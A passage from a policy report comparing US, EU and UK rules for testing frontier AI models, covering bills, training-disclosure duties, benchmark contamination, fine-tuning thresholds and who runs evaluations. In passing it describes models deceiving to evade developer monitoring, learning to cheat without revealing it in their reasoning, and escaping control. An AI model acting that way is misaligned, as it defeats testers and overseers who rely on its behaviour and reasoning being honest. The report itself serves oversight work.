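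The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would address the weakness that the summer's break-ins exposed. It would also require far more staff than CAISI has now, because companies use many model versions that they never sell.

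The draft includes powers that have little to do with testing. CAISI could make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability gives a company a reason to test carefully and leaves it free to choose the tests, though compensation paid afterwards is of little use in a catastrophe.

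Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

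The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028. At the pace of spring 2026, developers would release another 36 models in that time. The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and develop standards, so a shorter one might produce worse tests.

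None of the three is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The companies' September accord on audits was voluntary, so officials have again set a deadline without a testing law to back it.

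### When should an official be able to forbid a model?

Other proposals focus on giving the government power to forbid models. In July, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a power can work without routine testing if the danger is already obvious, such as when a model is attacking hospitals, but it is much less useful against a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

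Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a launch if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk using almost the same numbers and requires the harm to come from a single incident. A model that helped criminals steal $2 billion through thousands of small frauds would therefore not meet that definition.

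Anthropic's draft bill would create a power to block releases, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in June without having to show that anyone was likely to die. A law with a high threshold could protect companies from such orders if it replaced the government's looser powers. The threshold would make government action more predictable for developers but leave officials somewhat less free to act on early signs of danger.

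### State laws and the four rules compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require more disclosure than testing. Both make large frontier developers report serious incidents and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company has to describe its testing and keep to that description, but it does not have to give the state its model or wait for approval. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that reportable incidents under both laws can include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California applies SB 53 will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

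California had considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards, subject to outside audits, before releasing a model. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

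| Law or proposal | Duty to test | Duty to give access | Duty to wait | Power to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, if the Commission demands it | No official approval needed | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No | Not in the order, but officials have used export controls |
| Current British arrangement | No | No | No | No |
| British cyber bill clause | Yes, if ministers require it | Yes | Not among its reported powers | Sanctions for companies that do not comply |
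| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only through the developer's own framework | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes | Yes, to independent organisations | No licence needed | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes, to independent organisations | Yes, until approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes, to government evaluators | Yes, before internal or public use | Yes |

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

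Judging whether voluntary access is enough would require a list of all frontier releases, showing which models government testers saw beforehand and for how long. No such list is public. CAISI and AISI give totals that combine tests before and after release, and neither reports how many models its testers never saw. Supporters of the voluntary system could strengthen their case considerably by publishing these figures.

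There is no public record of what developers did with testers' findings, and the dispute over Fable 5 is only one case. Such a record would help to decide whether officials need the power to block a release. That power would add little if companies fixed nearly every serious flaw before launch, but if they often launched over testers' objections, giving testers access to models would not be enough.

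The effect of legal duties on releases is easier to measure. Researchers could repeat the comparison of delayed releases for the years before and after August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If delays became more common in the EU but not in Britain, enforcement would be a likely cause. Researchers would need a large sample, because the present gap between the EU and Britain would amount to only four models in 100 releases, and one company's decision could account for that. The results will not be available before late 2027.

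How often the tests are right is the hardest thing to learn, because everyone can see the mistake when a model passes and then causes harm, but nobody finds out what a blocked model would have done. A government that forbids releases could therefore make the same error for years without discovering it. For now, this makes a duty to give testers access much easier to defend than a requirement to obtain a licence before release, since testers with secure access could study models before and after release and compare their predictions with what happened.

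## What governments ask about training and fine-tuning

Testers with access to a model can see how it behaves, but not necessarily how the developer produced that behaviour. Two models can get the same score for different reasons. For example, one of them may have seen the test questions during training.

Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning includes post-training and any further training by a customer.

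### How training can mislead a tester

The simplest problem is contamination, in which a test's questions or answers get into the training data. The model can then repeat answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 40% of them without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of them, it will get those 50 right and about 60 of the other 150, which raises its score to 55%.

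*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a likely case. OpenAI's GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did much worse on programming problems that the website LeetCode published after the models' release or training cutoff, the date when their training data ends. A sharp drop around that date suggests the models had seen the older problems, though the newer ones may have been harder. Testers can avoid this by using only questions newer than the cutoff, if the developer tells them the date, but they may have few questions left, which makes the scores less precise.

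Testers cannot reliably detect contamination from a model's answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method worked consistently across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that contamination could be concealed at either of the two training stages it examined. The developer's records are a better source, but they can also miss contamination, because test questions reach web-scale training data by many indirect routes and a search for matching text will miss a paraphrase.

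Contamination may cause a false alarm on a test of dangerous knowledge, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of safeguards, it makes the model look safer than it is. For example, a model trained to refuse every request on a published list could get a perfect score and still comply with harmful requests that are not on the list.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever it writes that it is going to cheat on a task. The model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. A tester who reads its reasoning would find nothing suspicious in either case. The tester would need to know about the penalties to judge how far to trust the reasoning.

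Further training after a test can also make the test's results invalid. Someone who fine-tunes the released model on a small set of harmful questions with full answers can weaken refusals that held up through weeks of red-teaming.

### The American reporting duty

The United States was the first of the three jurisdictions to make developers report on training. In Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

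Companies had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of their red-teaming and what they had done in response. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

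The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. This lower threshold partly dealt with the problem that a small specialised model can be dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models.

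In September 2024 the bureau proposed making this survey a regular requirement, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau by email of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned to carry out in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

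The proposal counted fine-tuning as training. Few companies would have used 10^26 operations for fine-tuning alone, but once a company had reported a large run, the bureau could ask about any activity related to training the model. The bureau wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different kinds of input, which could have included how they taught a model to refuse requests or treated its reasoning. The bureau did not propose to ask specifically whether test questions had got into the training data.

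The burden would have been modest. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies, all of them rich, and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau also said the threshold exceeded the computing power used for all or nearly all models then in use, so the rule would have applied mainly to the next generation.

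Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. This ended the programme before the Commerce Department had made its proposed rule final, so companies never had to send the quarterly notices. Trump removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could give a similar instruction if Congress keeps the necessary powers in force.

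### What American testers get instead

Officials now ask for access to models more than for documents. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access to covered frontier models, but the White House's published text includes no request for training data, training methods or the amount of computing power used. Developers also do not have to tell officials about planned training runs.

The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the 2026 order the federal government's most far-reaching venture into the AI market so far. Its *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that Biden's order required companies to notify the government and share test results but did not encourage them to share the models themselves. However, the government now asks for less on training than it did in 2024.

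According to NIST, developers also "frequently" give CAISI non-public versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST mentions information-sharing under the agreements but does not specify whether this includes information about training, and it does not mention fine-tuning access.

A working copy of a model without safeguards is more useful than a written description for finding out what the model can do today. CAISI can also reduce the risk of contamination by using secret questions, an advantage of testing by a government with security agencies.

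Even with secret test questions, a tester cannot tell whether the developer taught the model to hide its reasoning, or how much the model will change between the test and the launch. If the developer used separate fine-tuning to produce a version without safeguards, that version's abilities may differ from those of the public version. CAISI would need to know how the developer made it to judge whether the results apply to both.

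### What the EU requires developers to record

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained a model, even if no one asks to see the documentation. Under Annex XI, they must describe the training process and methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimise for.

Developers must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation. They must give its type and origin, the number of data points, how they obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how they checked it for unsuitable sources and bias. They must also record how much computing power and energy training used, and how long it took. For models with systemic risk, they must add a detailed account of their evaluations and results, their red-teaming, and changes to the model through alignment and fine-tuning.

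Companies that sign the Code of Practice can record most of this in a standard *Model Documentation Form*. It also settles who may see each item:

| Information about training | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps, methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and broad categories of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
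| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Length of training | In days, and in days of chip use | As a range, such as one to three months | No |
| Computing power | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
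| Energy used | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers must give companies that build on the model the information intended for them without being asked. The AI Office gets its part only on request, and national authorities can get theirs only through the AI Office. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the authority strictly needs.

The form's recommended lengths are about 400 words for the training process, 200 for the reasons behind the main choices and 300 for how the developer obtained the data. A 400-word description can explain that a company trained a model first on web text and then on human preferences, but it is unlikely to reveal whether one of the many rewards used in post-training taught the model to conceal something. The form also has no direct questions about contamination or penalties for written reasoning, so the AI Office would have to use its power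 to request further information.

The form covers only the first part of Annex XI, which applies to all general-purpose models. According to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the Code's safety and security chapter covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk.

### The public summary of training data

Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. This applies to open models, even those exempt from the technical documentation requirement. The European Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

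The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template explains that the summary has three parts. The first gives general information, such as the types of content and their sizes, given in broad ranges. The second lists the sources of data, including public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data generated by other AI models. The third describes how the developer processed the data.

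The summary covers both pre-training and post-training. Developers have to name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies only have to name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have to name a private dataset obtained from a third party only if its use is already publicly known or they choose to reveal it. This rule doesn't apply to datasets licensed commercially from rightsholders.

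The summary mainly serves copyright owners and others who want to enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, according to a recital of the Act cited in an AI Office presentation (2025). That makes it less useful to testers. A website with a few hundred test questions holds very little text compared with a large news site, so it may well fall outside the top 10%. Even if the website were listed, a tester would not know whether the developer had filtered out the questions.

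### What the Model Report must contain

The Code's Model Report is more useful to testers than the public summary. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office a high-level description of the model's training method and data, and to explain how these differ from the method and data used for their other models. They must also provide the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything) and describe the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse to discuss.

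The report must include all test results relevant to severe risks, explain how the developer got the model to perform as well as possible, and describe what access internal and external testers had. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let the AI Office see, for instance, whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from refusals that the developer counted as failures. Five examples are too few to reveal rare behaviour, but the office can ask for more.

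Signatories must report changes that affect how well their safeguards work, and the Code gives the example of a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. They must also describe their safeguards' limits, such as the Code's example that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to spot in future. These rules come closer than the documentation form to requiring developers to disclose whether training has hidden something from testers. But a developer could truthfully report that the reasoning is still legible while omitting the training penalties that made it less honest.

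Timing is another weakness. The interim report that a company may send at launch must justify its decision to release the model and cover any wider changes in risk, but need not describe the training. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office might have the company's argument that the model was acceptable without knowing what the company trained it on.

The Code has stricter rules for later changes. If further post-training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do in a way that undermines the original justification, the company has to update its report. If the company made the change deliberately, it must repeat the full risk assessment before customers get the new version. Companies also have to outline the techniques they plan to use on the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning of what to test next.

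Under the Code, developers should give outside evaluators relevant training data, test sets and past results "as appropriate", along with access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission.

The Code does not list fine-tuning access among the things evaluators should receive. But it names fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full abilities, and requires tests of whether safeguards can resist attacks that use it. An evaluator could therefore reasonably argue that adequate access includes fine-tuning. The developer could reply that the words "as appropriate" leave the decision to the developer. The AI Office has not published a ruling on this.

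### When a modifier becomes the provider

Much fine-tuning happens outside the company that built the model. A hospital software firm may train a general model on medical records, or a hobbyist may train an open model to stop refusing requests. The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, but it does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

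Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

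Take a model with 200 billion parameters, another name for its weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words into which a model divides text. The usual estimate of its training compute is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the reported figure, and a model trained with 30% less compute would still be above the threshold. Under the American order of 2023, the developer would not have had to report the model, because the general threshold was more than five times higher than the model's training compute. In the EU, the AI Office could learn the figure of 1.8 × 10^25, while a national authority would see only the order of magnitude, 10^25.

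A company that modified this model would become its provider if the modification used 6 × 10^24 operations. To reach that threshold, it would have to train all 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion more tokens, which few companies could afford. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold, but that could be more than enough to teach the model a new specialism or stop it from refusing requests.

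If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a developer's secrecy about compute could nearly halve how much further training another company may do before it takes on a provider's duties.

A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. If the original model had systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties for such models.

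The high threshold spares thousands of businesses from regulation for making small changes to a model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach it at present and expects it to matter more in future. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because removing a safeguard takes very little computing power, even though making a model more knowledgeable may take a lot.

The guidelines leave the Commission some room to deal with this. In principle, a business that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third rule is only an indication of that. The Commission could argue that a small amount of fine-tuning had changed the risk enough to qualify. But a business that had relied on the published threshold would have good grounds to object.

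For now, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer, which must test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect customers' training data and refuse dangerous jobs. The developer of an open model can do neither once it publishes the weights, so it needs to assess beforehand what others could turn the model into.

### What Britain has requested

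Britain asked companies about training before it had an institute to test their models. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The paper described voluntary practices for companies, including sharing information about their models with government, letting outside evaluators test them, and checking training data for material likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

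Auditing data in this way could prevent a danger that later tests can only detect. If a developer removes detailed work on making viruses more infectious from the training data, the model may never learn it, and safeguards will have less to block. But auditors need access to the data early, because a company that has spent months training a model has a strong financial reason not to start again.

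AISI asked for fine-tuning access in its 2024 account of its first year of testing. The request mattered for closed models, since AISI can fine-tune open ones without asking. AISI also reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which could mean anything from a briefing by engineers to detailed training records.

This arrangement lets AISI ask detailed questions that a standard form would leave out. A tester who notices that a model's reasoning has become unusually short can ask the company's researchers what they changed. But the company can decline to answer, and if AISI receives nothing in writing, AISI may later find it hard to establish what the company told it.

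### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators without legal powers sometimes ask developers to formally confirm facts about a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model and its development. The answers helped METR judge how far it could trust the reasoning, but METR could not verify them and had to treat them as assumptions. METR also could not verify OpenAI's later assurance that METR's findings agreed with OpenAI's internal results.

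METR visited Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 but did not audit how either company trained its models, and assurances about training were still needed.

An attestation is still more useful than no statement. It commits the company to a specific claim that an employee or a later investigation could contradict, and a refusal to make one is also informative. The wording matters a great deal, because a company that trained on close paraphrases of the test questions could still truthfully say, "We did not train on your test questions." Evaluators would learn more by also asking about paraphrases and answers, and how the company searched for them.

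### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to guard their training methods. A competitor that learned which data mix or post-training technique produced an advance might save months of expensive experiments. Hostile states want the same information. Each official or evaluator who holds it is another person spies can target, and a legal promise of confidentiality does not protect it from hacking.

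Developers also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. A detailed list of training data could help copyright owners sue them, and an honest account of post-training could show that they rushed their safety work. During the debate over the template, Open Future (2024) argued for a detailed public summary and wrote that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it.

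Developers have a much stronger case for withholding information from the public than from a regulator that keeps it confidential. The three main government schemes all include some protection. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets that developers send to authorities, the American proposal of 2024 would have treated companies' answers as confidential, and Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure and intellectual property rules. But the EU's national authorities and the AI Office together include many possible readers, so the Commission has a reason to give national authorities less precise figures.

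*Frontier AI Auditing* describes two ways to limit how many people see a secret. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive information. A clean team consists of people who may see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An evaluator could bring a secret set of test questions to a clean room, where a program would search the developer's training data for them. Only the number of matches would leave the room, so neither side would have to show its material to the other. The developer could still supply an incomplete copy of the data, and the program might miss paraphrased questions.

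Fine-tuning access reveals little about how the developer trained the model, so the threat to trade secrets is fairly small. The security risk is greater, because a fine-tuned model without safeguards may be the most dangerous version of the model. Testers can reduce that risk by fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers and deleting the result afterwards. The Code also requires evaluators to have proper security procedures, and calls for background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights.

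Many of the facts that testers need most would give away little to a competitor. Without disclosing its full training method, a developer can state when its training data ends, whether it searched that data for the tests, whether it rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, and what it changed after the testers finished. Governments could ask for short, signed answers to these questions before every test and demand full records only when the answers look wrong. The EU already has the power to do this and to fine a company that misleads it. CAISI and AISI would have to write the questions into their agreements.

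| Jurisdiction | Item requested | Legal force | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 to January 2025 | Training activities, custody of weights and red-team results for models above 10^26 FLOP | Compulsory until Trump rescinded the order | Commerce Department |
| United States, 2024 proposal | Quarterly notice of large training runs, and answers to questions about them | Never took effect | Commerce Department |
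| United States, since June 2026 | Access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days | Voluntary | Federal agencies |
| United States, CAISI agreements | Models with reduced or removed safeguards | Voluntary | CAISI |
| European Union | Annex XI documentation on training process, data and compute | Compulsory, with exemptions for some open models | AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
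| European Union | Summary of training content | Compulsory | The public |
| European Union | Model Report, including training method and data | Commitment by companies that sign the Code | AI Office |
| European Union | Relevant training data and the least-safeguarded version, as appropriate | Commitment by companies that sign the Code | Outside evaluators |
| European Union | Documentation of modifications above one third of the original compute | Compulsory for providers, but the threshold is non-binding guidance | AI Office on request |
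| United Kingdom, 2023 paper | Information about models, and checks on training data | Voluntary | Government and outside evaluators |
| United Kingdom, since 2024 | Fine-tuning access and information on development | Voluntary | AISI |

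## Whether government staff or outside evaluators should run the tests

Access to a model and honest answers about its training are of little use unless the testers can recognise a problem and are free to report it. Government staff can hold classified knowledge and do not depend on the developer for their pay. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, often have specialist skills and can start before a government has built its own team. A government can also combine the two by hiring outside evaluators or by accrediting them (certifying that they are fit to do the work).

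All three governments use both their own staff and outside evaluators to some extent. They differ more in who chooses the outside evaluators, who pays them and who decides what they may publish.

### Why governments want their own testers

A tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work. An evaluator without a security clearance could not write the hardest questions or mark the answers. The UK AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that even working out how an attack might unfold often requires highly sensitive information about the attackers.

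Government testers also don't risk losing a paying customer when they report a serious flaw in a company's model, although CAISI may worry that the company won't share its next one.

But governments have their own interests as buyers and users of these models, and White House officials worried about China may not want to hear that an American model's release should be delayed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator can disclose a payment, and a person with a tie to the company can stay out of the work, but it is much less clear what an official should disclose about loyalty to a government's policy.

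Government pay can also make it hard to hire evaluators. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, proposes a new laboratory to evaluate models for the Commerce Department. One of its reasons is that such a laboratory, unlike a traditional government office, could recruit from the same pool as industry. AISI has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that an ordinary government body can sometimes do this too.

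### What outside evaluators add

Some of the best tests come from outside government. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that assesses biological threats, has a Virology Capabilities Test. A government that wanted an equivalent would have to find virologists, write the questions and compare models' answers with those of experts before it learned anything about a new model.

Outsiders also bring different methods. Charnock and colleagues argue in their January 2026 study of access that outside reviewers can expose blind spots in a developer's own tests. The same reasoning applies to a government's tests.

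Expertise does not guarantee an evaluator inside access, however. Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators who do get inside access may have too few people for the job. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, the incident was so large that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

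Developers also worry that evaluators who work with several companies will unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern justifies good security procedures, but it hardly favors government staff, since CAISI and AISI see competing companies' models too.

### Partners in Britain and the United States

AISI pays for outside help even though it has more than 100 technical staff. On 1 July 2025, the British government awarded Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract to support AISI's research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. The contract was worth twice the original estimate of £2.5 million. The notice gives no reason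 for the increase and does not list the tests.

Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. A government that wants outside help can therefore find plenty of applicants, but we do not know how many of the 18 could have tested a frontier model well.

AISI also tests models in parallel with the better-known outside evaluators. For instance, both AISI and Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Apollo's findings could serve as a second opinion. AISI supports other outside evaluators through its grants and its Inspect software.

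In the United States, CAISI gave SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations. In February 2024, NIST had launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop methods and standards. Joining it did not entitle a member to test unreleased models.

The 2026 arrangements give outside evaluators little role, because officials both decide which models are covered and review them. An evaluation company might conceivably become a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409, but the government has published no criteria for that status. Congress could expand outside evaluators' role by passing the FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act.

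### The EU's tender for testing services

The AI Office has some experience of running tests itself. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the office as its example of an institution that runs tests others have designed. The office has turned to contractors for tests of its own.

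The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five deal with particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents.

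For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and where to set thresholds. They build new tests that only the Commission may use, adapt public ones, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief the office on new models and incidents. The office can also order larger jobs, such as red-teaming or an uplift study.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million in spring 2025. By July the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to the procurement website licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

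FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the three-year weapons lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot, according to its announcement *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and the project runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the rules well but is not fully detached when judging whether they work.

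The contracts are small. According to *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post, the weapons lot was worth €1.8 million when the Commission first announced it. If the final contract was close to that, six organisations will share about €600,000 a year, enough for a few specialists. The whole tender is worth less than two months of AISI's budget. This money can pay for good tests, but not for an in-depth examination of every frontier model.

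The same few specialists also work for more than one government. SecureBio, for example, now has contracts with both CAISI and the AI Office. The two governments avoid paying twice to develop similar tests, but a mistake in one test could mislead both.

SecureBio has also tested developers' models without safeguards. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must take their recent contracts with developers into account. A strict interpretation of this rule could exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, but under a loose one, a developer could reasonably ask why a competitor's recent contractor was examining its model.

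### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The AI Office's contractors work for the regulator. Separately, Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers that sign the code to bring in qualified independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. These evaluators test the model for systemic risks in addition to the developer's own staff.

A company does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the company must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would increase the risk. A cheaper,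 slightly less capable version of an existing model could qualify.

This exception saves evaluators from repeating work, but it relies on the company's own comparison. A model that went on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore avoid outside testing because it is similar to an older model that outside evaluators never tested. This should rarely matter for the most capable new models, because they usually score higher than models from mid-2025.

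The second exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that did not want outside evaluators could offer terms that good ones would turn down. But it must justify its use of either exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask to see the terms.

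To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, handle information securely, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These requirements do not prevent the developer from choosing and paying the evaluator, though the developer must explain its choice in the Model Report.

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as internal ones, including computing power, engineering help and, for most tests, at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much the model has changed. Ordinary queries might be enough for a minor update, while a large increase in capability would warrant full access to the model's internal workings.

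While experts were still drafting the Code, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the demands for time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice. That was true, since selected assessors then worked under strict conditions. But a rule that copied existing practice would not have lengthened tests as short as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

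### The conflict when developers choose their evaluators

A developer that hires an evaluator usually wants to launch its model. It can choose a firm with a reputation for mild reports, offer more work if it likes the result, and use a confidentiality agreement to keep a bad result private. Even if most evaluators are honest, the developer can decide which of them the public hears from.

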